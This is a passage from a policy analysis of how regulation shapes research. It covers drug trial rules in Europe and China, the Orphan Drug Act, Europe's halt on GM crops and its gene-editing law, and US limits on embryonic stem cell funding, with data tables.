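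Such weak evidence is common. According to the Institute for Progress, a 2024 review examined 37 substitute measures used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, researchers had published no combined analysis of trials showing that an effect on the measure predicts an effect on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong links between the two.

Proving that a substitute measure works also takes years. On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted bone density as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials. The project started in 2013 and took about 12 years, even though the necessary trial data already existed. Only four other substitute measures were in the same programme at the time, so the programme is unlikely to shorten trials for many diseases soon.

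### Rare diseases and the opposite push

Drugs for rare diseases have few buyers, but companies must still pay for trials. In 1983 the US Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act to encourage companies to develop these drugs. The act offered a tax credit worth half the cost of trials, plus seven years of exclusive sales from approval. From 1984 a disease generally qualified if it affected fewer than 200,000 Americans.

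Yin's *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008) compared rare diseases with uncommon ones that narrowly missed qualifying. According to Pacific Research Institute (2017), a free-market think tank, Yin found that the act raised the yearly number of new trials for long-established rare diseases by 69%. An earlier draft, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (2006), puts the rise at 68% and gives the yearly counts, which average as follows.

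| New trials per year | 1981–83 | 1984–94 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 rare diseases | 11 | 72 | 6.4-fold |
| 148 uncommon diseases | 19 | 70 | 3.6-fold |

The raw counts imply that trials for rare diseases grew about 76% more than the others, close to Yin's estimate. But trials for rare diseases were already growing proportionally faster beforehand, rising from 7 to 16 between 1981 and 1983 while the others rose from 15 to 24, so some of the later gap might have opened without the act. Yin also notes that if companies moved money from uncommon diseases to rare ones, his method overstates the gain.

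For the rarest diseases, the increase came mostly in the first few years, probably because companies revived drugs they had shelved. The increase lasted for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, but the draft's data include only nine such diseases.

Some companies qualified by dividing a common disease into narrower ones. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify, but one company obtained the benefits for a drug aimed only at its late stages. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug to other patients, so the company can still reach the larger market. In the draft, Yin estimated that 25% of the trials generated by the act were for such artificial subdivisions. At least 10% were relabelled work that companies would have done anyway. These trials are not part of the 68%, which covers only diseases on a long-established list.

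His best evidence comes from six diseases, including AIDS, that grew too common to qualify. New trials for those diseases as a whole fell by 30%, while trials for subgroups of their patients small enough to qualify almost quadrupled. Some of this subdividing is medically justified, since a drug may work only for one genetic type of a disease. But companies most often subdivided diseases just above the limit, as one would expect if they wanted the tax credit.

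Matheny (2013), in *The economics of pharmaceutical development*, found no significant jump in prescriptions at the 200,000 threshold, possibly because the act's incentives raise prices. He measured patients' use of the drugs, so his result does not contradict a rise in trials.

The Orphan Drug Act may matter less today. The FDA approved 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the act and 274 between 2006 and 2015, with most of the growth in rare cancers. Bagley, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*, doubt that the act is still responsible for many of these approvals. Prices have risen enough that a drug with few patients can now pay for itself, and genetic tests make it easier to identify small groups of patients who will benefit. Congress cut the tax credit from 50% to 25% of trial costs in 2017.

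## Clinical trial rules in Europe and China

A company can avoid slow paperwork by running its trial in another country, but it cannot lengthen a patent that way. Rules on how to run a trial are therefore a good place to look for evidence that regulation moves research abroad. Europe tightened its rules in 2004, and China loosened many of its rules from 2015. Europe's share of the world's trials has since fallen and China's has risen steeply, which drug companies often cite as proof that the rules caused these changes.

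### What the European directive required

The EU adopted its Clinical Trials Directive in 2001 and gave member states until May 2004 to write it into national law. Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles (2006), in *The Clinical Trials Directive*, list protecting patients and reducing bureaucracy among the directive's aims. Before enrolling anyone, the trial's sponsor (the company, university or charity responsible for it) needed approval from the national regulator and an ethics committee. Sponsors also had to follow international standards for making the drug and running the trial, and to report any changes and the final results.

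The directive also made insurance and a yearly safety report compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Impact assessment report on the revision of the "Clinical Trials Directive" 2001/20/EC* (2012), these duties hardly varied with a trial's risk. A hospital comparing two long-approved drugs had much the same obligations as a company giving a new molecule to people for the first time. Some countries had much looser rules before the directive. Germany only asked sponsors to notify the authorities, and Britain exempted trials in healthy volunteers.

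*National Differences in Requirements for Ethical and Competent Authority Approval* explains that an EU directive sets a goal and lets each country choose how to reach it. A sponsor running one trial in four countries therefore applied to eight bodies, which sent back different questions at different times. The Commission found that national regulators' responses differed in about 80% of multinational trials, although their final decisions were usually the same. One trial with 280 sites required 100,000 photocopied pages.

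### Costs, delays and the number of trials

The Commission's figures on cost come from ICREL, an EU-funded study that collected data from sponsors, ethics committees and regulators for 2003 and 2007. Companies needed about twice as many staff to get a trial authorised. Administrative costs for universities and charities also doubled, and companies' insurance premiums rose by 800%. The average wait between finishing the trial plan and enrolling the first patient grew by 90% to 152 days, which implies it was about 80 days before the directive.

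The evidence on the number of trials is weaker. Sponsors applied to run 5,028 trials in the EU in 2007 and 4,400 in 2010, a fall of 12%. The Commission later cited a 25% fall between 2007 and 2011, and Prescrire (2013), a French drug journal, objected that the Commission should have considered worldwide trends. The choice of 2007 as a starting point also matters. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) reports that the same database held only 3,969 trials for 2005, so the number grew by 27% in the first years of the directive before it fell. Some of that growth may be artificial, because France and the Netherlands applied the directive two years late and the database may have missed some of their earlier trials. There is no EU-wide count from before 2004.

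Hartmann instead collected figures from the national regulators of the six countries that authorised the most trials. He estimated the yearly trend from 2001 to 2009 and compared the average number of applications in the three years before each country applied the directive with the average in the three years after.

| | Yearly trend, all trials | Company trials, before to after | Academic and charity trials, before to after |
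|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | +5.0% | +11% | +70% |
| Spain | +2.5% | +25% | −20% |
| Netherlands | −1.9% | −13% | −16% |
| Germany | −2.3% (not significant) | Incomplete data | Incomplete data |
| France | −3.0% | −18% | −20% |
| Britain | −5.3% | −12% | −57% |

All six countries had to apply the same directive, so it alone cannot explain why Italy gained and Britain lost. Italy waived fees for non-commercial trials and put a 5% levy on drug companies' advertising budgets to pay for independent research. In 2009 it set stricter insurance requirements, and its academic trials fell for the first time in eight years. In Britain, local health service bodies had added their own approvals to the national ones. The decline there levelled off from 2006, when the government introduced standard contracts for trials.

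National policy clearly had a strong effect, but the directive may still have held back all six countries. Applications grew by about 7% a year in the United States, 8% in Canada and 4% in Japan over roughly the same period, and of the six only Italy kept pace with Japan. Hartmann does not treat the three non-European countries as a proper control group, and he warns that other factors could have influenced the results. His German figures are also distorted, because sponsors rushed in applications in early 2004 to beat the new rules.

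Universities and charities suffered most. ICREL found that companies' applications rose by 10.5% between 2003 and 2007, while those from non-commercial sponsors fell by 25.6%, although the fall was not statistically significant. A European cancer trial network started 23 new studies in 2003 and 10 in 2007. The directive very probably slowed trials, made them more expensive and stopped some academic ones. The evidence that it drove out companies' trials is much weaker.

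The extra rules did have some benefit. At a 2007 conference the Commission held with the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, a large majority of delegates agreed that the directive had improved the protection of people in trials. Nobody seems to have measured the size of the improvement.

### Europe's shrinking share

IQVIA's *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe* (2024), a report for the drug industry federation EFPIA, counts company-sponsored trials in 22 registries. It defines Europe as the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Its world totals count a trial once for each region where it has a site.

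| Company trials started | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5,802 | 7,703 | 9,265 | 7,990 |
| Europe | 1,287 | 1,400 | 1,396 | 997 |
| Europe's share | 22% | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| European trials that also ran in other countries | 714 | 869 | 941 | 697 |

Until 2022 the number of trials in Europe did not fall, but Europe's share did, because companies were starting many more elsewhere. The number of European trials then dropped by 29% in a single year. If the number of trials elsewhere had stayed at its 2013 level, that drop would have left Europe with 18% of trials instead of 12%, so growth elsewhere accounts for more than half of the lost share. The loss of European trials came almost entirely from those confined to one European country, which fell from about 570 to 300. International trials, which companies could move most easily, were nearly as common in Europe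 in 2023 as in 2013. Registries add trials late, so the 2023 figures may rise.

The drop came in the first full year in which every new trial had to follow the regulation that replaced the directive. The EU passed this regulation, which binds member states directly, in 2014, but it took effect only on 31 January 2022 and became compulsory for new applications a year later. A sponsor now sends one application, and the countries concerned assess it jointly, although each still makes its own decision, as *Clinical Trial Authorisation* describes. The change was meant to win trials back, but IQVIA judges that Europe has at best held its position.

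Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much of the decline to blame on the new regulation. Between 2018 and 2023 the number of company trials fell by 29% in Europe as a whole. It fell by 23% in Britain, which left the EU and never adopted the regulation, and by 7% in the United States. Within the EU, Germany lost 33% and Spain 1%. IQVIA credits Spain's early preparation and good cooperation between companies and hospitals, and blames slow contract negotiations and strict data protection laws for part of Germany's decline. The EU's rules on trial approval therefore seem to matter less than what happens in each country's hospitals. French authorisations also fell by 23% between 2015 and 2017, before the EU's rules on trials changed.

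IQVIA also found that recruiting patients took longer in Europe than in the United States, and that approval times were not the main difference between the two. The finding on approval times deserves some weight because it does not help the case of EFPIA, which paid for the work and campaigns for faster approvals.

More recent figures are counted differently but also show a decline. IQVIA's *The case for investment and change in European life sciences* (2025) puts Europe's share at 30% in 2016 and 21% in 2024. The IQVIA Institute counts every country in a trial separately and puts Western Europe's share at 27% in 2025. That was still the largest share of any region, but companies used Western European countries 17% less than in 2019.

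### The Biotech Act

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a European Biotech Act that would speed up approvals again. For a multinational trial, the time allowed from application to decision would fall from 106 days to 76, or from 75 to 47 if the regulators have no questions. *The Proposed European Biotech Act 100 Days On* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, notes that these limits would cover trials of all medicines, including ordinary chemical drugs. Member states were still discussing the trial rules in July 2026, according to a meeting agenda from the Council of the EU (2026).

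The EU's current system is slower than its own timetable. *EU makes progress toward 2030 clinical trial goals* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the median wait for a decision was 118 days in the first quarter of 2026. About 40% of trials enrolled their first patient within 200 days of applying, and the EU wants to raise that share to 66% by 2030.

In November 2026 the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, working for EFPIA, concluded that the reform would make European approval times competitive with those of the United States and China (Quotidiano Sanità, *Sperimentazioni cliniche. Con il Biotech Act autorizzazioni in 75 giorni*, 2026). It also warned that hospitals would still be slow to start trials (Redacción Médica, *La industria farmacéutica ve en la Ley de Biotecnología una palanca*, 2026). The effect on a drug's total development time would be small in any case, because saving 30 days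 on each of three successive trials shortens a ten-and-a-half-year development by about 2%.

### China's reforms

In 2015 China's drug regulator had a backlog of 22,000 applications to test or sell drugs. In August that year the State Council, the country's cabinet, ordered an overhaul. According to *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*, the regulator then hired more reviewers, gave priority to important drugs, and let generic drug makers register some of their studies instead of waiting for permission. By the end of 2017 the backlog was gone.

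Some changes made the rules stricter. In 2015 the regulator made companies check the trial data behind 1,622 applications and then inspected them for fraud. In 2017 it joined the international council that sets common standards for drug testing, according to *China's reform of the regulatory system for medical products and its impact* (Song, Sang and colleagues, 2019). China moved towards the American and European model and had enough staff to run it.

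The largest change for companies planning a trial in China was approval by default. Until 2018 they had to wait for explicit permission, and *Balancing medical innovation and affordability in the new healthcare ecosystem in China* names delays at this stage as a main reason new drugs reached China late. Now a company may begin a trial if the regulator has not objected within 60 working days, about three months. In 2019 China also stopped requiring hospitals to be certified before hosting trials, and they now only have to register. *Implementation status and quality improvement strategies of the record-filing system* reports that the number of trial hospitals has grown rapidly since.

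In 2024 China's drug regulator began a pilot scheme, in areas including Beijing and Shanghai, to decide on trial applications for some innovative drugs within 30 working days. In 2025 it opened a 30-day route to eligible drugs nationwide. According to a working paper from the Council of the EU, authorising a trial typically takes 7 weeks in China and 15 in the EU, though the procedures are not directly comparable.

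China's share of all trials started worldwide, including academic ones, rose from 8% in 2013 to 29% in 2023. Universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors run about three quarters of China's trials, but company trials also nearly doubled between 2018 and 2023, from 727 to 1,412. The United States still had more company trials in 2023, at 1,719.

### Rules, money or patients

Most studies of the reforms compare the years before and after 2015, but other things that could affect trials were also changing. *Trends of Phase I Clinical Trials of New Drugs in Mainland China* found that the number of Phase I trials grew by an average of 37% a year from 2011 to 2020. That average includes four years before the reform, and the state had been funding new drugs and trial centres since 2008. Many founders of Chinese biotech companies had trained or worked abroad, and from 2018 the Hong Kong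 stock exchange let such companies list before they had any revenue. According to IQVIA, the public insurance scheme also began paying for more drugs, and recruitment is easier in China because many patients have not yet had other treatments.

*Evolution of Early-Phase Anticancer Drug Investigations in China* links the reform to faster and more numerous trials, and to a shift from near-copies of existing drugs towards drugs that are the first of their kind. It gives the 1.4 billion people from whom Chinese hospitals can recruit as another reason for these changes. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much each factor contributed.

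*Can the accepting foreign clinical data policy improve innovation investment* (2025) uses difference-in-differences, with a control group, to study the Chinese regulator's decision to accept data from trials abroad. It finds that Chinese drug companies affected by the change invested more in innovation. The result held after accounting for companies that applied for trials after 2018, when approval by default began. This is the best evidence that a change of rules, and not just more money or talent, stimulated research. But the study measures spending, which need not lead to new drugs. State subsidies or returning scientists could also bias the estimate if they went disproportionately to companies that stood to gain from the rule.

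No study here estimates what share of China's growth came from regulation. The reforms probably mattered a lot, since a company with money, scientists and patients still could not start a trial while its application waited in a backlog of 22,000. But without the money and patients, regulators would have had far fewer trials to approve, even if they made decisions faster.

### Whether moving a trial delays a drug

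Companies can run their trials elsewhere when one region's rules become burdensome. In the main trials that companies submitted for EU-wide approval around 2010, 65% of the patient data came from outside the EU. The Commission concluded that companies tended to shift their trials to other countries, though it admitted it had no final proof that the directive was the cause.

Even a company that stayed in Europe faced only a limited delay. The directive was associated with about 72 extra days before a trial enrolled its first patient. Over three trials in a row, the delay would total about seven months, or 6% of a ten-and-a-half-year development, and less if the company prepared each trial while the previous one was finishing. A company that moved might avoid most of that delay, but it would have to find new hospitals, and inspectors would find it harder to check the data.

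Regulators also do not accept every foreign trial. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve the lung cancer drug sintilimab on the basis of a trial run only in China, because it doubted the results would apply to American patients. A company that wants to sell worldwide still needs trials in several regions, which helps explain why Europe has kept its international trials better than its purely national ones.

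Most of the new trials in China run only there, so the country's growth does not consist mainly of trials taken from Europe. IQVIA notes that the later-stage ones are often meant to win approval in China or nearby. In *The changing landscape of anti-lymphoma drug clinical trials in mainland China*, the share of domestic trials rose from 80% in 2005–2015 to 94% in 2016–2020. If foreign companies had been moving their international trials to China, that share should have fallen.

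When fewer European patients can join trials, some may lose their only way to get a new treatment, even if the drug reaches Europe on time. Fierce Biotech reports IQVIA's estimate that Europe's falling share of trials means about 60,000 fewer European patients taking part.

The directive probably did slow the growth of medical knowledge from academic trials, because a university hospital usually cannot move its research abroad. The Commission found that when the obstacles are too great, "these clinical trials are simply not being performed." Many academic trials test how best to use existing drugs. ISIS-2, for example, found that aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, given straight after a heart attack, each cut the risk of further heart attacks and similar events by a quarter, and together cut it by half. Neither drug was new, so if nobody had run the trial, a count of new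 chemical entities would not have shown the loss.

It is harder to tell whether China's looser and better-staffed system has sped up the worldwide frontier. Many of the substances launched in 2025 were on sale only in China, and the United States still led on first-in-class cancer drugs. So far the reforms have done more to give Chinese patients new drugs than to produce drugs that nobody else would have made. But most drugs that companies began testing under approval by default have not yet reached the market.

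## Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

Europe's Clinical Trials Directive slowed drug testing, but companies could still sell the drugs they tested. The EU went much further with genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists change directly in the laboratory. From late 1998 until 2004, it approved no new GM crops for sale. Field trials remained legal, so the halt is a test of how research responds when companies do not know whether they will ever be allowed to sell the results.

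### A halt without a law

A company had to notify a country before planting a trial there, and needed a separate authorisation to sell a crop. The EU authorised its first GM crops for growing and import in 1998, including a herbicide-tolerant soybean, and then stopped authorising them. According to *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004), the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed in June 1999 to suspend all applications until the EU had stricter laws on the safety and labelling of GM products and on tracing them through the food chain. Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001. People called the suspension a "de facto moratorium" because no legislature ever voted for a ban.

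The EU rewrote all its GM legislation between 2000 and 2003. Since then, according to the European Commission (2010), a company can sell a GM product only after an EU-wide scientific assessment of its risks to health and the environment. If a breeder crosses two approved GM plants to combine their traits, the offspring needs a new EU authorisation, whereas in the United States it needed no new risk assessment if regulators had already found each trait safe.

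### Field trials

Companies and universities notified the EU of 264 field trials in 1997 and 56 in 2002, a fall of 79%, according to the European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008). The United States recorded its highest number, 1,141, in the same year that Europe recorded its lowest. The totals are not directly comparable, because the United States requires a notification every year, while a European notification covered 2.6 years on average. But the counting rules cannot explain such a large difference in trend.

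The number of European trials recovered only partly after the new legislation. In 2007 there were 111 notifications, but 31 of them came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004. The 15 older members had about 80, less than a third of the 1997 figure.

The mix of trials also changed. Maize rose from 26% of notifications in 1991–2001 to 57% in the years up to 2007, while oilseed rape fell from 21% to 3% and sugar beet from 16% to 1%. Research institutes and universities accounted for about half of notifications when the new rules took effect and 15% in 2007. As with clinical trials, academic researchers seem to have coped worst with the paperwork. Vandals had also destroyed many trials, according to the Commission's study, and a large company can absorb such losses more easily than a university can.

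### Cancelled projects

In early 2002, researchers working for the European Commission sent questionnaires to European companies, universities and public institutes that worked on GM plants, and interviewed some of them. Over the previous four years, 39% of respondents, and 61% of the private companies among them, had cancelled GM research projects, according to a Commission announcement that Times Higher Education reprinted as *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003).

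CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, from the Commission's research news service, reports that about 22% of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling. Others named low public acceptance or doubts about the future market. If the 22% is a share of all respondents, legal uncertainty was the main reason for more than half of the cancellations. If it is a share of those who cancelled, most had other main reasons.

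Companies routinely drop projects, and the survey has no comparison group to show how many they would have dropped in four ordinary years. Respondents who wanted looser rules also had a reason to blame the existing ones. The researchers expected a surge of trials once the new legislation was in place, but trials recovered only modestly up to 2007. This suggests that they overestimated how much the halt alone had been holding companies back, or underestimated how much the new rules would hold them back.

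### Did the research move to America?

According to the Commission's announcement, large biotechnology companies had moved research, field trials and sales of new GM crops out of the EU, and small ones had stopped taking part in innovative plant research. Klaus Menrad, one of the survey's authors, told the NZ Herald that companies were more likely to leave the longer the halt lasted. Neither source gives the number of projects or jobs that moved.

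US trials peaked between 1998 and 2002, while Europe's were collapsing, which is consistent with trials moving from Europe to the US but does not prove it. US trials had been growing rapidly since 1987, and they fell by 24% between 2002 and 2007 even though Europe was still running far fewer trials than before the halt.

European scientists were doing early research on crops that produce medicines, but few took it as far as field trials. According to Lheureux and Menrad, 11% of European laboratory projects on GM plants involved health-related substances such as antibodies. Yet Europe had only 16 field trials of such plants in 1991–2001, whereas the United States had 315 between 1991 and mid-2002, most of them after 1999. Lheureux and Menrad also cite an analysis of scientific publications that linked the unclear legal situation to falling output in plant biotechnology, so the halt on sales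 may have weakened basic research as well.

### Consumers or ministers

European shoppers did not want GM food, so companies might have cut their research even if ministers had kept approving crops. CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU* attributes the whole fall in trials to public opposition, although CORDIS's article on the survey gave the unclear law as the main cause.

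The effects of public opinion and the halt are hard to separate because public opposition led to the halt. European Sources Online's *Public hostility scaring biotech companies away, warns Busquin* reports that majorities opposed GM crops in six of the 15 member states, and that the governments of five of those six started the halt. Comparing countries helps a little because every member state was under the same halt.

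| | Trial notifications, 1991–2001 | Trial notifications, late 2002–2007 | Overall public support for GM food, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | More than 500 | 73 | No |
| Italy | 272 | 6 | No |
| Britain | 209 | 6 | No |
| Spain | 180 | 162 | Yes |

Trials nearly vanished in Italy and Britain but continued in Spain. Spain's notification count is somewhat inflated because the country requires a new notification every year, but when the Commission counted every site in every year, Spain still had about twice as much activity as France. Public opinion may explain why trials continued in Spain. Another possible reason is that Spanish farmers were already growing about 25,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize, so companies had customers there.

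The timing of the fall in trials fits legal uncertainty better than consumer refusal. Support for GM crops fell in almost every member state between 1996 and 1999. It then levelled off in France and Germany and rose everywhere else except Italy, but trials kept falling until 2002 and recovered only after the new directive took effect. Consumer refusal probably still explains much of the initial fall, since companies would have faced reluctant buyers even if the ministers had not acted. The legal uncertainty probably made the fall deeper and longer.

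### How an importer's rules reach other countries' farmers

Grain from thousands of farms is mixed in silos and ships. A cargo of ordinary maize can therefore contain traces of a GM variety that the buyer's country has not approved, and the authorities there may turn it away. According to a European Commission study (2009), exporters respond by selling to buyers known to cause few problems, charging more to cover the risk, or no longer trading. A farmer who has never planted the new variety can lose sales because a neighbour did. The importing country is harmed too, and according to the study, European livestock farms that depend on cheap feed might have to relocate.

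Countries normally differ in which GM crops they approve. Phillips and Williams (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs*, report that developers had proposed 144 distinct genetic modifications by 2011, and that no country had approved all of them. Countries that grow GM crops account for 95% of world trade in soybeans and 72% of world trade in cotton.

In 2017, a Kansas jury ordered Syngenta to pay $217.7 million to more than 7,000 maize growers after its GM maize led to the loss of China as an important export market (Seed World, 2017). The case does not measure Europe's influence, but it shows the risk a developer takes by selling seed before a large importer has approved it. The award was about six times the industry's estimate of the cost of getting a major crop trait approved worldwide.

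A cautious developer therefore waits for all the main importers to approve a crop before selling the seed. Suppose American regulators approve a soybean in year 10, Japan's in year 11 and the EU's in year 14. If the company waits for the EU, American farmers get the seed four years late. A small importer cannot cause such a delay, because exporters can sell elsewhere. Likewise, in the earlier example, Norland's extra trial slowed the worldwide frontier only if its market was big enough.

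### The crops that did not arrive

In 2009 the economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman and the plant scientist Alan Bennett looked for such effects worldwide. They studied "quality" traits, such as better nutrition or slower ripening, which benefit consumers or food processors. Most GM crops on the market instead have traits that help farmers, mainly weedkiller tolerance and insect resistance.

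UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* summarises the study, in which the team traced the history of 558 quality innovations. They found that the number of innovations levelled off around 1998 and then declined, when the team would have expected growth. Zilberman said the drop was most closely linked to the European halt and its effects on regulators in other countries. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body, paid for part of the work.

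The team also listed 49 quality innovations that developers expected to launch by 2015. *International Trade and the Global Pipeline of New GM Crops* (2010), a reply from Commission researchers, counted 91 new GM crops due between 2009 and 2015, only 18 of them with quality traits. The halt had therefore not stopped GM crop development worldwide. Farmers planted GM crops on 59 million hectares in 2002 and 170 million in 2012. If European rules did slow the frontier, they slowed it mainly for crops meant to appeal to consumers.

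### Why approval costs fall hardest on small crops

The cost of approval is one reason quality traits might have suffered more than farm traits. Cost estimates vary enormously, mainly because they cover different things. The table uses figures from Phillips and Williams, Bayer (2023), and *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) from ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes biotech crops.

| What the estimate covers | Who made it | Cost | Time |
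|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of one modification in one market, lowest estimate | Economists | $73,000 | Not given |
| Approval of the first GM trait in a species, in one developing country | Economists | $0.5–5 million | 2–7 years |
| Approval to grow a crop in two countries and import it into five | Industry | $35 million | Not given |
| Discovery to launch, 2011 survey | Industry | $136 million | 13.1 years |
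| Discovery to launch, 2022 survey | Industry | $115 million | 16.5 years |

By the industry's own figures, approval accounts for about a quarter of the total cost of a new trait. AgBioWorld, a site that supports crop biotechnology, quotes a rule of thumb that the share is about half. It also gives company estimates of $7 to 15 million for getting one insect-resistant maize approved in three countries where it would be grown and in their main export markets.

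The industry surveys deserve caution because the companies that supplied the numbers also lobby for lighter rules. AgroPages notes that the 2022 survey covered only four large developers and only major commodity crops. Still, it is plausible that development takes over three years longer than a decade ago. One of the main academic estimates, by Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford in 2007, counts only the direct costs of approval. According to ISAAA's *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops*, the indirect costs, such as keeping a crop out of markets that have not approved it, are probably significant but harder to estimate.

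Phillips and Williams show how such costs affect companies' choices. Suppose a company earns $10 a year for every hectare planted with its seed. To recover $35 million in ten years, it needs 350,000 hectares a year, which is easy for a popular maize or soybean but out of reach for most vegetables. In at least 40 countries that grow maize, the company could not expect to recover even the lowest likely approval cost within ten years. Phillips and Williams add that regulators have explicitly rejected few if any GM crops on safety grounds. In many small markets, companies have never applied for approval.

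### Technical difficulty and mergers

Lheureux and Menrad found that the share of European field trials devoted to quality traits had been declining since 1995, three years before approvals stopped, and that the same thing was happening in the United States. Crops with these traits are harder to sell profitably. A farmer growing a potato with special starch, for example, has to keep it separate from ordinary potatoes all the way to the factory. Similar crops bred by conventional methods had not sold in large numbers either. Subramaniam and Reed's history of US approvals describes some GM products that failed commercially even after regulators had cleared them.

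Graff and colleagues had no comparison group that could separate the effect of the halt from these problems, and the worldwide decline has only one starting date to test. American regulators may also have contributed to the decline, independently of Europe's halt. *Regulatory slowdown on GM crop decisions*, a 2006 letter in Nature Biotechnology, examined eleven years of their decisions and concluded that the process had become slower. American trials of medicine-producing plants grew after 1999, which is evidence against the idea that Europe's halt discouraged every ambitious crop, although European import rules threatened those plants less because they were not meant for the grain trade.

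Mergers are another possible explanation. In the United States, large companies had bought many independent seed firms, and Moss (2009), in *Transgenic Seed Platforms*, asks whether Monsanto, the largest, had used its market power to shut out rivals and slow innovation. Reduced competition could explain why companies kept improving the same few profitable traits. But mergers explain the European collapse poorly, because American trials peaked while the American industry was consolidating. Expensive approvals may also have encouraged the mergers, because a large company can spread the cost of a regulatory department over many products.

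The halt probably made consumer-oriented crops rarer worldwide, given the trade risk and the cost of approval, but the evidence does not support calling it the main cause of their rarity.

### Gene editing and the 2026 law

The 2001 rules were disputed again when scientists learned to edit a plant's own genes. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012 and lets researchers change DNA at a chosen point without leaving a foreign gene behind. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with these new techniques fall under the GM legislation. A crop with one small edit that ordinary breeding might also have produced therefore needed the same kind of authorisation as one carrying a bacterial gene.

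The ruling restricted sales and field use but left laboratories free to develop the technique. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a reprint of a European Parliament announcement, lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize as already on sale or well advanced outside the EU.

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified that a plant qualifies, the law treats it like an ordinary plant. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or to produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, however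 small the edit.

That exclusion could redirect research, because it keeps the heavier rules for the traits companies used to test most. Herbicide tolerance alone made up 42% of the traits in European field trials between 1991 and 2001. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists other limits, including restrictions in organic farming, unresolved worries about patents, and the lack of an equivalent route for edited animals and microbes.

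The regulation came into force in July 2026, but according to the European Commission it will apply only from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. Until then the old GM rules cover every edited plant, and the Commission still has to write the detailed verification procedures. Slovakia and a German organic breeding association have each filed a court case against the law, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, a September 2026 article by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops.

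If the law survives, economists could compare traits that move to the lighter rules with herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal traits, which do not, much as Rogers compared medical devices. They would have to allow for companies having already changed their plans, which they may have done because they have known since the Commission's proposal of July 2023 that lighter rules were likely.

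## Limits on research itself: stem cells and dangerous pathogens

The EU's halt on GM crops blocked sales but left research legal. In 2001 the United States began to limit research itself, in two fields. In August it restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. That autumn, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people, and Congress passed laws controlling which laboratories and scientists could keep dangerous pathogens. Universities and public institutes did much of the work in both fields, so counts of scientific papers are a fair measure of it.

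### What the August 2001 policy allowed

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to study human development and eventually to treat disease. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, and Congress had barred federal funding for such research in 1995, so Thomson used money from a biotechnology company. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, offered to pay for work on cells that others had already isolated. The NIH had not yet made any grants when George W. Bush became president and put the applications on hold.

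On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. Scientists could use federal money to study cell lines (stocks of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory) that already existed on that date, but not to create new lines or study newer ones. The policy did not restrict private, state or local money. President Obama ended it in March 2009.

The limit was tighter in practice than it looked. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem* (Moon and Cho, 2014) cites a count in which only 21 of the 78 approved lines were fit for research. Scientists who also studied newer lines with private money had to do that work in a physically separate laboratory.

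Yet no federal grant had paid for this research before. The policy tightened funding only relative to what scientists had come to expect in 2000, so any estimate of its effect depends on what would otherwise have happened. The two main studies both estimate this by looking at another new field of biology.

### Citations to the founding papers

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list the NIH had drawn up in June 2001, and counted the papers that cited them each year up to 2007. For comparison, they did the same with 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a natural process by which cells switch off particular genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but no US policy singled out RNA interference, and the methods are so different that researchers could not easily switch between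 the fields.

The method is difference-in-differences with a foreign comparison added. Suppose that in one year American scientists write one paper on RNA interference for every foreign one, but only two on stem cells for every five foreign ones. American stem-cell output is then 40% of the level expected from RNA interference. The table gives this percentage for each year.

| Year | US stem-cell output, as a share of the expected level | Significantly below 100%? |
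|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 64% | Only marginally |
| 2000 | 89% | No |
| 2001 | 49% | Yes |
| 2002 | 43% | Yes |
| 2003 | 40% | Yes |
| 2004 | 67% | Yes |
| 2005 | 74% | Yes |
| 2006 | 66% | Yes |
| 2007 | 79% | No |

Furman and colleagues put the average loss at 35 to 40%, concentrated in 2001–2003. They also compared American output with other groups of papers. It was 46% below the expected level in 2002–03 when compared with ordinary papers from the same issues of the same journals. Compared with research on adult or animal stem cells, it was 36% below, and that gap had disappeared by 2004–07.

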